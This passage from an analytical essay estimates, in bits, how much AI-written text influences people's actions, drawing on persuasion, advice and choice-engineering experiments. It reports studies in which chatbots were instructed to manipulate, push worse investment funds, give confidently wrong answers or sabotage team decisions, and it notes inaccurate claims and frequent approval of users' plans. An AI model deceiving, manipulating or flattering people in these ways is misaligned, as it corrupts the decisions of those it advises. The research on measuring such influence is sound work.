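| Pay for a trial of a supplement | 9.7% | 11.0% | 1.3 | 0 |

Only the effects on petitions and investments were statistically significant. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't learn this until the end, so as far as they knew, their decisions had real consequences.

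The figures are low partly because the cards were persuasive too. Everyone in the experiment got a one-sided case, so the gap measures only what a chat adds. Instructing the AI to manipulate people made little difference to what they did. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained manipulative techniques with the instructions and 8.8% without them, but the signing rates were 40.3% and 38.8%, which was not a significant difference.

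Akbulut and colleagues offered each participant a petition that matched their final opinion. Someone the AI had turned against a policy could sign a petition against it, and someone it had won over could sign one in favor. The study counted both as signing, so its outcome measure also misses the AI's influence on which side people took.

Suppose an AI argues for a policy in half of its chats and against it in the other half, and people can then sign a petition for or against the policy. Whichever side the AI argues, 40% of people sign, and 70% of the signers choose the AI's side. Whether someone signed then gives no information about which side the AI argued, but which petition they signed, if any, gives 0.047 bits on average.

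### Why ratings can't stand in for actions

In the petition experiment, the message affected action by routes other than the recorded opinion, so the bits measured in ratings need not be an upper limit on the bits that reach people's behavior. The data-processing inequality would set that limit only if the recorded opinion were the sole route.

In Study 2, the persuasive chats raised support for the petition by 0.15 SD on average, which converts to 0.004 bits. Signing carried at least 0.028 bits, about seven times as much. If people's earlier opinions also affected whether they signed, the appropriate limit is the information in the new ratings once the earlier ones are known. This limit is 0.011 bits if the correlation between ratings before and after the chat is 0.8. It would reach 0.028 bits only if the correlation exceeded 0.92.

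A seven-point scale misses small changes of opinion, and the calculation includes only shifts in the average, so changes in attitude may explain some of the influence it left unaccounted for. But the strategies could also work without changing attitudes. A person who has just planned when to sign, or pledged to do so, may sign without thinking any better of the cause.

The opposite happened in the investment experiment. Among people who initially preferred a different fund from the one the AI was promoting, 65% switched after the chat, compared with 35% after the cards. That difference amounts to 0.066 bits, about nine times the figure for the decision to invest part of the bonus, although the figure for investing includes all participants. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues showed a similar gap between belief and willingness to post. Researchers therefore have to measure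 actions separately, because effects on actions can be larger or smaller than effects on opinions.

Measuring one action isn't enough to show how much a text can steer people either. If Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had recorded only the clicking task in Study 1, their chats would have seemed to have almost no effect. The p-value and group sizes imply that the extra 2.3 clicks correspond to about 0.0008 bits, less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for signing. The signing estimate also leaves out any later effects, such as a participant telling a friend about the cause or opening the organization's emails.

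The actions also required little effort or sacrifice. Signing took a name and an email address, and the donations came from money that participants had received minutes earlier. Each was a single choice that researchers presented right after the chat. Vaccinating a child or leaving a job is a much bigger decision, and an AI might have to keep influencing the person for weeks. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues call for research on decisions with higher stakes. Outside an experiment, an AI might also choose which action to ask for, and could pick one that its reader was already close to taking.

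Participants were also paid for their attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, examined 1.5 million petitions on Change.org, which had added an AI writing tool. They compared changes over time between petitions with and without access to the tool, and found that it altered the petitions' text but not their outcomes. The tool wasn't randomly assigned, and it helped people write petitions but didn't talk to potential signers. The result therefore doesn't contradict the effect of a seven-minute conversation, but it suggests that helping people write petitions with AI isn't enough to bring in more signatures.

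## Experiments that compare many messages

Capacity is a maximum over everything an AI could write, but most persuasion experiments test two to eight kinds of message. Some researchers have tried to get closer to that maximum by testing many models and prompts at once, and others have used software to search for the most effective option.

### Four ways to make a chatbot more persuasive

The largest comparison is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied the model's size, its training, its prompt and the information it had about each participant. In the average condition, the AI moved opinions 9.4 points further than a control.

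Larger models were more persuasive. Among models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added 1.59 points. But size made no reliable difference among commercial models, whose developers use different training methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the later one, moved them by 8.6 points.

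The team also trained models specifically to persuade. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. It worked better to use a reward model, a second AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%.

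The most persuasive of the eight prompts was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some prompts based on well-known persuasion techniques did worse than the basic one, including instructions to draw out the participant's views before arguing and to appeal to the participant's moral values.

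| Change | Added effect (points) | Bits from switching |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 | 0.0007 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 0.0035 |
| Reward model choosing replies (open models) | 2.32 | 0.0016 |
| Reward model choosing replies (commercial models) | 0.63 | 0.0001 |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt instead of basic prompt | 2.29 | 0.0015 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 | 0.00005 |

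The last column shows how much a participant's final rating would reveal about which of the two versions they had talked to, assuming an even mix of the two and a standard deviation of 25 points. The team reports only the effects in points.

The tiny figures in that column understate how much these changes add to capacity. A sender can also choose a neutral chat, so capacity depends on the distance between the best message and the neutral one. Bits grow with the square of that distance, so a small improvement adds more on top of an already large effect than it would alone. Replacing the basic prompt with the facts-and-evidence prompt raises the information from 0.020 bits to 0.032, a gain of 0.012 bits. The 2.29-point difference between the two prompts amounts to only 0.0015 bits by itself.

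### Finding the best combination without being fooled by luck

The best performer among hundreds of combinations usually looks better than it is, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues avoided most of it with cross-fitting, in which researchers divide the data into parts and predict the results in each part using only the other parts. They predicted the effect of each combination of model, training, prompt and personalization, picked the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, and then checked how far those participants' views had moved.

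The average effect in the chosen conversations was 15.9 points, 69% above the overall average of 9.4. Among participants who had initially disagreed with the AI's position, it was 26.5 points instead of 15.2. With the same standard deviation of 25 points, the increase in the overall average effect raises the information from 0.025 bits to about 0.07. An average over 500 people is uncertain by roughly two points either way, so the improvement is real, though its exact size is less clear.

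In the most persuasive conditions, the AI made 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16%. But when the team told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a change that was not statistically significant.

Even this study tested only a few hundred combinations. Its newest models date from early 2025, and its prompts were limited to those the researchers thought of. The 15.9 points are therefore another lower bound.

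### How much strategies really differ

In the petition experiment by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, the choice between the best and worst of the eight strategies carried only about a tenth as much information about whether people signed as the choice between the best strategy and a neutral chat. Most of the measured capacity therefore comes from having a persuasive conversation instead of a neutral one.

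Part of the gap between the best and worst strategies is due to chance. Sampling error probably accounts for nearly a third of the variation between the eight results. The true effects would then have a standard deviation of about 2 points.

The same fraction gives a reasonable correction for the winner's curse, which is to move each strategy's estimate about 30% of the way back toward the average of 19.7 points. The best strategy falls from 23.7 points to about 22.4, and the worst rises from 16.2 to 17.3. If about half of people sign overall, the correction halves the information from switching between these two strategies, from 0.004 bits to 0.002. The information from switching between the best strategy and a neutral chat falls less, from 0.041 bits to 0.036.

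The correction may lower the winner's estimate too much, because the winner could draw on all seven of the other techniques and so had an obvious reason to do well. But a similar combined prompt in the Levers study was less persuasive than the prompt that concentrated on facts.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a smaller trial, also found little difference between techniques. In it, 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with the help of an AI. An AI with a manipulative aim swayed people about as much as one that also used established psychological strategies. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a difference of several points.

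### Why 200 prompts didn't give 200 measurements

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used many more prompts in their first study. About a third of the people who got a persuasive chat, or roughly 2,100, talked to an AI with a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. Because each prompt had only about 11 participants, the study can estimate the average effect of the pool but not how much individual prompts differ.

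With 11 people per prompt and an overall signing rate of about half, the prompts' signing rates would vary by about 15 points by chance. Even if all 200 prompts were equally good, the top one would probably appear to beat the average by about 40 points.

Calculating mutual information directly from the 200 signing rates would be just as misleading, because sampling error would add about 0.07 bits to the estimate. If the prompts' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, like those of the eight strategies, the correct figure for a sender who uses the prompts equally often is about 0.001 bits, so the bias would be about 60 times as large.

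Even after subtracting the expected bias, the estimate would still have a random error of about 0.007 bits, several times the true value. To reduce that error to half of the true value, the experiment would have needed about 30,000 people in this group alone.

### Guessing at the best message

Researchers can't test every message, but the spread of effects among the few they test may indicate how effective the best one would be. Suppose the true effects of all possible strategies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of eight random strategies would then beat the average by about 2.8 points, and the best of a million by about 9.7. The expected lead grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of strategies, so each further gain requires trying many more strategies.

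The results depend heavily on the shape of the curve, so the table compares the bell curve with a Laplace distribution, which has the same standard deviation but more extreme values. The bits are calculated for a choice between the best strategy and a neutral chat, assuming the average strategy adds 19.7 points and about half of people sign overall.

| Strategies tried | Best strategy's lead, bell curve (points) | Bits | Best strategy's lead, Laplace (points) | Bits |
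|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 | 0.037 | 2.9 | 0.037 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 0.046 | 7.3 | 0.053 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 | 0.063 | 19.4 | 0.113 |

An experiment with eight strategies can't tell these two cases apart, because the best of eight would have almost the same lead in both. The best of a million would have twice the lead in one case as in the other. No experiment has tested the tail where they differ, and giving each of a million strategies 1,000 readers would take a billion conversations.

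Either curve could also be too high or too low. Many of a million prompts would be near-copies of one another, so the best would probably get fewer signatures than if they were all different. The signing rate also can't exceed 100%, and some people won't sign whatever they read. But there may be a rare kind of argument that works far better than anything in the sample, and we couldn't detect it by extrapolating from eight ordinary strategies.

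The reward model in the Levers study came closest to searching a large space of messages. It chose among 12 drafts at each turn, so a conversation of the average length, seven turns, could take about 36 million paths. This added only 2.32 points for open models and 0.63 for commercial ones. The small gains are weak evidence that much better replies don't exist, because the reward model could only choose well if it predicted people's reactions accurately. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also note that it chose between drafts written under the same prompt, and that the commercial models' drafts may have been too similar for the choice to matter. A search across prompts might have produced larger gains.

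### Spending more participants on the promising messages

An adaptive trial uses early results to decide what to keep testing. In a method called successive rejects, researchers try every option on some participants, drop the worst, and divide the next participants among the remaining options. This avoids assigning more participants to options that clearly don't work.

It helps less when the options are similar. If researchers test 64 strategies on 8,000 people, an equal split gives each strategy 125 people and a standard error of about 4.5 points, more than twice the 2-point spread in true effects. If they run six equal rounds and drop the weaker half after each, the two finalists end up with about 1,300 people each and a standard error of 1.4 points. But each strategy gets only about 21 people in the first round, and the standard error of its signing rate is 11 points, so the researchers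 would drop the best strategy in that round about a third of the time.

Adaptive trials also don't remove the winner's curse. A strategy that survives several rounds probably had some good luck, and one that the researchers dropped early probably had some bad luck, so comparing their averages exaggerates the gap. The safest remedy is to test the surviving strategies again on new participants.

### Searching for a sequence of rewards

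Experiments on simple choices show how well software can search for effective options without testing every one on people. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes a game in which a person chooses between two buttons 100 times, sometimes earning a small reward. The designer has to place exactly 25 rewards on each button and tries to get the person to press one particular button as often as possible. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards in advance, so specifying one takes about 155 bits.

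Dan and Loewenstein first simulated a player who follows Q-learning, a standard model in which the player keeps a running estimate of each button's value and tends to press the one with the higher estimate. When the target button's rewards came early and the other button's came late, a simple rule of thumb, this player chose the target 55% of the time. It did so 64% of the time under a schedule that software had optimized for it, and 70% when the software could also adjust the rewards after every choice.

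These gains depended on the right model of how the player learns. Software that assumed a different learning model reached only 53% with a fixed schedule and 52% with an adjustable one. A search through an enormous number of possible schedules can therefore do worse than common sense if it relies on wrong predictions.

Dan and Loewenstein held a competition to find out what works on people, and used successive rejects to pick the winners. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the most successful entry. Of the 3,521 people tested in the competition, 262 played against two nearly identical versions of this algorithm. Those 262 chose the target button 69.8% of the time, about five percentage points more than people who faced the best fixed schedule.

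The algorithm began by rewarding every second press of the target button, then every third, and so on, which gave players a pattern to follow. If a player tried the other button, the pattern stopped until the player returned to the target. The algorithm scheduled the other button's rewards for times when the player was likely to be pressing the target, or left them until the end. Players tried to earn as much as they could, but they earned only about as much as they would have by pressing at random.

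If the algorithm could steer people toward either button equally well, each choice would carry an average of about 0.12 bits of information on which button the algorithm was favoring. A player's overall share of choices would carry about 0.6 bits, assuming the shares follow a bell curve. The 0.6 bits is more than twice the highest figure from the experiments on conspiracy theories, but the players had no prior opinion about the buttons and each reward was worth one cent. The rewards were also not text, so the result isn't evidence of what an AI's writing can do. But it does show that many small inputs, each depending on what a person has just done, can have a large combined effect.

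Shani-Narkiss and colleagues started from a hunch that people are drawn to regular patterns, not from a mathematical model of learning. Other researchers have had success with models learned from data. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an artificial opponent using a neural network that imitates human choices. The opponent then tried to steer real people. *AI's influence on human decision making*, a summary from CSIRO, the Australian research agency where two of the researchers worked, lists three kinds of experiment, which covered choosing between actions, holding back a response and making decisions that involve another player.

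*Learning to Lie* (2025) compares the two approaches directly. An AI assistant advised teams of people for 25 rounds and tried to harm their decisions in the last 15. Twelve teams faced an assistant that used a hand-built model of human thinking, and 13 faced one that used a model learned from data. The second did significantly more damage, and only its damage was too large to attribute to chance. Twenty-five teams are too few to settle which approach is better, particularly since a hunch won the much larger competition.

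### What knowing the reader can add

The adjustable schedules had an advantage because they could respond to the player. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much such knowledge can help. They compare a controller that acts blindly with one that first senses the state of the thing it is trying to control:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

X is the initial state and C is the controller's action. ΔH_closed is how much a controller that senses the state can reduce entropy between the initial and final states. ΔH_open is the largest reduction a controller could achieve without sensing the state, from any starting distribution. I(X;C) is the information the sensing controller has gathered about X. Each bit of information it gathers can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

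A lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a person can only press its switch or leave it alone. Without looking, the person can't make the lamp's state any more predictable. If the person looks first, they gain one bit of information and can make sure the lamp is off, which removes one bit of uncertainty. If they misjudge the lamp 10% of the time, looking provides only 0.53 bits, and the uncertainty falls by the same amount.

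Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proves this by treating a controller that has sensed something as a blind one with a narrower range of starting states. Its remaining uncertainty about the start is H(X|C), and acting can reduce this by at most ΔH_open, so the final entropy is at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open. Entropy therefore falls from its initial value, H(X), by at most H(X) − H(X|C) + ΔH_open, where H(X) − H(X|C) is the information sensed.

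For an AI persuader, X would be the reader's initial opinion, C the message the AI chooses for that reader, and the final state the reader's opinion afterward. The theorem then limits how uniform the AI can make its readers' opinions. Capacity instead measures how many different outcomes the AI could select. An AI that brought every reader to the same opinion would remove all the entropy, but if that were the only opinion it could produce, its capacity would be zero.

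No method of personalization in the Levers study added more than one point. The information could include the participant's initial rating, their reasons for it and nine further facts, such as age, education and party. The rating alone can carry up to 6.7 bits, so the theorem allowed a far larger gain than the team found. This small effect isn't evidence about the limit, because an upper limit doesn't predict what an AI will achieve. The models may have made poor use of the information, or the same arguments may have worked on nearly everyone.

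Testing the theorem would also require the full distribution of ratings before and after, not just the average effect. If every reader moved up the scale by 10 points, the AI would have had a large effect without reducing the entropy of their opinions.

Moreover, the AI in the comparison group could learn about the participant during their conversation, which lasted about seven turns, because people usually reveal their opinions when they talk about politics. The experiment therefore compared an AI that knew something about the participant at the start with one that had to find out. Comparing a conversation with a single message comes closer to testing the value of sensing, but the two also differ in length. Researchers could remove that difference by showing some participants the replies an AI had written to somebody else, although those replies might not make much sense to them.

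The button experiment allows a cleaner comparison because both kinds of schedule had the same number of rewards. The winning algorithm could gain up to one bit of information from each choice it observed. Raising the target's share of choices from about 65% to 70% reduced the entropy of a typical choice by only 0.05 bits, so even a successful adaptive algorithm used a small part of what it could observe.

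### Estimating influence from transcripts

Experiments can test few messages, partly because each message needs its own group of participants. A method that estimated influence from existing transcripts would remove that need. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents one, called EELMA, for AI agents that browse websites, play text games or use software tools.

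EELMA trains neural networks to recognize which later state really followed a given moment in a transcript, and to reject later states taken from other transcripts. The networks make this judgment once with the agent's action visible and once without it. If seeing the action makes the true later state much easier to recognize, the action must carry information about what happens next. The difference between the two scores estimates

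I(A; S′ | S)

where S is the current state, A is the agent's action and S′ is a later state.

Counting how often each action leads to each state fails with text, because the same state can have many descriptions. In two puzzles whose true values were known, Song and colleagues had a language model reword the descriptions. Counting then had typical errors of 0.30 and 0.44 bits, while EELMA's errors were 0.05 and 0.13. EELMA also identified important steps. When an agent had to find a password and log in to a shop's administration page, typing valid credentials scored an average of 0.27 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.09.

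The negative score comes from EELMA's approximation, since the true value can't be below zero. Errors like these would obscure most persuasion results. For example, an error of 0.05 bits is larger than the information that the choice between a neutral chat and the best petition strategy provides about signing.

A more basic difference is that EELMA measures how much influence an agent has when it behaves as usual, whereas capacity is the most influence it could have if it chose its actions for that purpose. EELMA also counts some influence that is irrelevant to the agent's task. In one test, small models scored higher than a more capable model because they invented many kinds of invalid commands and got many kinds of error message in return. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, which is what a persuasion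 researcher would want to measure.

Another problem with applying such an estimator to persuasive conversations is that the AI's words depend on what the person writes. A reply can therefore predict an action without causing it, as when someone who has already decided to resign asks for a resignation letter. Researchers usually randomize only the prompt in persuasion experiments, so they can estimate the effects of different prompts but not of different replies.

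EELMA accounts for part of this by holding the current state fixed. If that state included the whole conversation so far, the estimator would compare people who had written the same thing and got different replies. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so among such people the reply would be close to a randomized message. In practice, no two people write the same conversation, so the estimator has to group similar ones. If it misses a difference in tone that affects both the AI's reply and the person's decision, the error returns. Researchers could reduce the problem by having the AI draft several quite different replies at each turn and sending one at random.

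The Levers study may already contain an example of transcripts misleading a model. Training on the most persuasive conversations barely made the models more persuasive. Some of those conversations probably changed people's views a lot because the people were easy to persuade, and copying the AI's side of the exchange would not reproduce that.

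## Experiments on advice and instructions people asked for

People who ask for advice want an answer and may not have a view yet, whereas participants in a persuasion experiment haven't asked to have their minds changed, and many already hold an opposing view. An AI's text could therefore influence people who ask for advice more, but measuring that influence requires a different experimental design.

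### Randomizing the recommendation

The simplest design offers people two options and randomly assigns which one the AI recommends. Researchers then compare the share of people who choose each option under each recommendation. If 75% follow the recommendation whichever option it favors, the recommendation carries 0.19 bits, as in the train-and-bus example.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used this design with investment funds. Participants first decided how much of a virtual income to invest, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund always paid more for the amount each person had chosen, however the index moved, but the choice looked like a trade-off because one fund had a lower fee per purchase and the other had a lower management fee. Participants' pay depended on the result.

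Some participants had to consult a chatbot before choosing a fund. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which picked the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers simply asked it to. In the experiment, though, the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote one fund or the other, chosen at random. Other participants got advice from a person who earned a commission if they chose a particular fund.

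| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose it when the adviser promoted the worse fund | Gap (points) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 | 0.23 |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 | 0.25 |
| Professional financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 | 0.15 |
| Other participants | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 | 0.08 |

Greubel and colleagues report the shares. The figures in bits are calculated from those shares, assuming that advisers promote each fund equally often. The other figures in bits in this section are also calculated, either from published results or from made-up examples. The row for professionals is the least certain, because only 200 investors talked to a professional.

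Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund, so the chatbot could help people or harm them, depending on its instructions. Telling people that the bank stood to gain from one of the choices didn't weaken its influence. Nor did being good at the task offer much protection. Among people who had invested enough for the fund with the lower management fee to be better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the other fund. (Some of the 87.7% may just have been following the rule of thumb that a lower management fee is better.)

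The recommendation's influence was 0.23 bits, about 45 times that of the choice of chatbot on Canadians' stated votes and five times the highest estimate for signing petitions. But GPT-4o without safeguards had the same influence when it argued for and against conspiracy theories, after accounting for people's earlier beliefs. Costello and colleagues had selected people for that experiment who were unsure about the theory they discussed, so not having a firm opinion may matter more than having asked for advice.

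### When people choose whether to ask

Greubel and colleagues required people to send the chatbot at least one message. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave made using the AI optional. In their first study, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of the participants could ask an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, as often as they liked. For each puzzle, the software randomly chose whether the assistant would give the right answer or confidently give the tempting wrong one.

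People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include cases where they didn't ask it for help. The setting therefore carries about 0.12 bits of information about whether someone with the assistant solved a given puzzle.

They consulted the assistant on just over half of the puzzles, and accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They had to decide whether to ask before seeing the answer, so among those who asked, whether the answer was right or wrong was still random. For them the figure is at least 0.44 bits per puzzle, nearly four times as high. This assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then solved the puzzle, and the figure would be higher if some of them didn't.

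The 79.8% is a misleading measure of influence because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer without help. The calculation in bits avoids this problem by comparing how often similar people solve the puzzle after each answer.

### Weight on advice

Many questions have a numerical answer, and people can move part of the way toward the number an adviser gives them. Psychologists have long studied this by having a "judge" make an estimate, hear from an adviser and then estimate again. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, trace this tradition, which has concentrated on human advisers. Its usual measure is the weight on advice:

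weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses that a bridge is 100 meters long, receives AI advice of 200 meters and then settles on 140, the weight given to the advice is 0.4. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate.

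Converting a weight into bits requires knowing how much the advice varies. Suppose that first estimates and advice follow bell curves with the same spread, that the advice is random, and that everyone gives it the same weight w. For an observer who doesn't know the first estimates,

I = ½ log₂(1 + w² / (1 − w)²)

A weight of 0.3 then gives 0.12 bits, 0.5 gives half a bit and 0.8 gives two bits. But if the AI tells everyone the same number, even a weight of 0.8 gives zero bits.

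An average weight also doesn't show how people used the advice. An average of 0.3 might mean that everyone moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that three people in ten copied it and the rest ignored it. If there were 64 possible answers, each equally likely as a first estimate and as advice, the advice would carry about 0.3 bits in the first case and about one bit in the second.

The measured weight people give to advice can be too high when the advice isn't random. People who get a second chance to answer may move toward the truth on their own, and because accurate advice lies in the same direction, they would appear to give weight to advice that made no difference to them.

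### Why a high rate of following advice isn't a channel estimate

The same limitation affects the largest trial of personal advice, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice.

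This rate is close to the 75% in the two-option example, but it doesn't show how much the advice influenced people, because the researchers didn't randomize what the AI recommended. Everyone who followed the advice may have already decided what to do, like the people who asked for a resignation letter, in which case the AI's text had no influence on them. The rate would be the same if the AI had picked one of 16 unrelated actions at random, 75.6% of people had taken that action and the rest had taken none of the 16. Its advice would then have carried about three bits.

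People readily report following advice. Even in the control group, who had chatted about hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed the AI's suggestions. The 16-point gap between the groups amounts to about 0.02 bits of information about which kind of conversation someone had, not about which action the AI recommended.

Luettgau and colleagues did randomize three features of the advice conversations: an emphasis on safety, an instruction to be specific, and access to personal details such as the person's age and their answers to questions about the problem. Only access to personal details made a reliable difference, raising the share of people who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. That increase amounts to less than 0.002 bits, and again it doesn't measure which action people took.

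People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that the AI wasn't merely repeating what they already planned to do. More than 60% said they had followed advice that an AI rater classed as high-stakes, so they weren't following only trivial suggestions. But both findings are correlations in self-reports, and people also shaped the advice through what they wrote. By the follow-up, well-being was no better in the advice group than in the control group, which had chatted about hobbies.

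One partial remedy is to record what people intend to do before they get advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, measures how often people accept an AI's recommendation by counting only the cases in which their first decision disagreed with it. This excludes people who already agreed, but some of the others might have changed their minds without advice.

An adviser can also have little effect because it adapts its advice to the person asking. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some received no advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet those who talked to the AI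 gave the charity £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 tries. In conversation, when it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. It explicitly or implicitly approved of the person's plan in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. The user was therefore influencing the AI's advice, and the experiment couldn't show how far people would have followed an AI that recommended an amount regardless of their plan. To find out, the researchers could have instructed it to recommend either £20 or £80, chosen at random.

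Even as a test of ordinary advice, the result does not rule out an effect. The published averages imply a 95% confidence interval for donations from about £10 lower to £1 higher than with no advice. Donations varied by about £25 between people, so a £10 drop would correspond to 0.03 bits.

### Two ways that medical advice can fail

A randomized trial by Bean and colleagues seems to suggest that people make poor use of AI advice even when they need it. The trial gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios to assess. The AI models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% (summarized in Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*).

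Two different failures could produce this gap. The person might leave out an important symptom, so that the AI never gives the right answer. Or the AI might give the right answer and the person might not act on it. If we ignore people who work out the condition by themselves,

share of people who are right = share who get the right answer from the AI × share of those who accept it

If everyone accepted the AI's right answers, it must have given them in about 35% of conversations. If the AI was right as often as it was when tested alone, people must have accepted only about 36% of its right answers. The overall result can't distinguish between these cases, but transcripts could, because they show what the AI told each person.

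*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap to people's difficulty in giving the AI enough context. *LexPilot* (2026) found a similar problem with legal advice. In that study, 16 students read about a real civil case for two minutes and then described it from memory to ask for advice. Students without legal training included 68.1% of the details that experts considered important, while law students included 86.6%, although the two groups wrote about the same amount.

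AI models often don't ask for missing facts before they give advice. Hua and colleagues wrote four cases in which a patient's first message sounds harmless or vague, and tested three models on each. In nine of the 12 first replies, the model suggested ways to manage the problem at home before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, a patient who reported vomiting and suspected food poisoning had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, but none of the models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. A prompt telling the models to ask questions first eliminated the premature advice in all 12 replies, but only one of the three models then asked the patient with diabetes about illness or medication in its first reply.

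Patients seem to want AI models to ask them questions. Sayres and colleagues had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with a standard Google model and a version trained to ask for context, in random order. Participants preferred the version that asked for context and rated it as more helpful, but the study didn't test whether they made better decisions.

Failing to ask the right question makes an AI less useful, but it doesn't limit how much the AI can influence people. The missing information should have gone from the person to the AI, while influence runs from the AI's text to the person's actions. If a model wrongly assumes food poisoning and the patient goes to bed instead of to a hospital, its text has had a strong effect. Only the second failure, in which people get an answer and don't act on it, would show that the text has little influence. The medical trial's headline result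 therefore doesn't measure how strongly an AI's text influences what people do.

Some evidence suggests that patients act on what an AI tells them. For a month, Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) randomly gave some patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually warned about the risks of medicines but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation. Patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from 23%.

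Only 17% of them used the chatbot. If it affected nobody else, it lowered the prescription rate among users by 27 points, even though a doctor had to agree to every prescription. That would be about 0.07 bits per user if their baseline was also 87%. The experiment randomized access to the chatbot, not its advice, so nobody knows whether a chatbot that favored medicines would have had an equal effect in the other direction.

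### Copying a string and running code

In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the AI could give only two answers, so its choice carried at most one bit. Suppose it had instead given a random number between 1 and 1,024, and 80% of people had copied it while the rest gave their own answers. Each person's answer would then have carried between seven and eight bits of information about the AI's number. In practice, many people would notice an absurd answer.

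People would have no reason to object to a random answer if they had asked for one. Suppose someone asks an AI for a 20-character password and copies it. If the AI chooses each character at random from a set of 64, each carries six bits and the password carries 120. Even if the person mistypes one character in a hundred, about 117 bits get through. That is more than 450 times the highest figure from the fund experiment.

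Code can carry even more information. If code is as predictable as English, at roughly one bit per character, a 2,000-character program might contain about 2,000 bits. Much of this doesn't affect what the program does, because programmers can write the same instructions in many ways. But some parts reach the computer exactly as the AI wrote them, such as a web address, a payment amount or an encryption key. A typical key has 128 random bits, so a program that saves one to a file puts the computer into one of 2¹²⁸ possible states. Because the reader can paste the program instead of typing it, the limit of about 10 bits per second on human action doesn't apply.

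The reader still has to run the program. If a share r of readers run it unchanged and the others don't run it at all, a 128-bit key carries an average of

I = 128 × r bits

If half of them run it, this is 64 bits. If one in a hundred does, it is still 1.28 bits, about five times the highest figure for the funds.

These examples are calculations, not experimental results. A password or a choice of greeting can carry many bits without mattering much. A program can have much more serious effects because, once running, it can send messages or delete files without the reader choosing each action.

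### Willingness and checking

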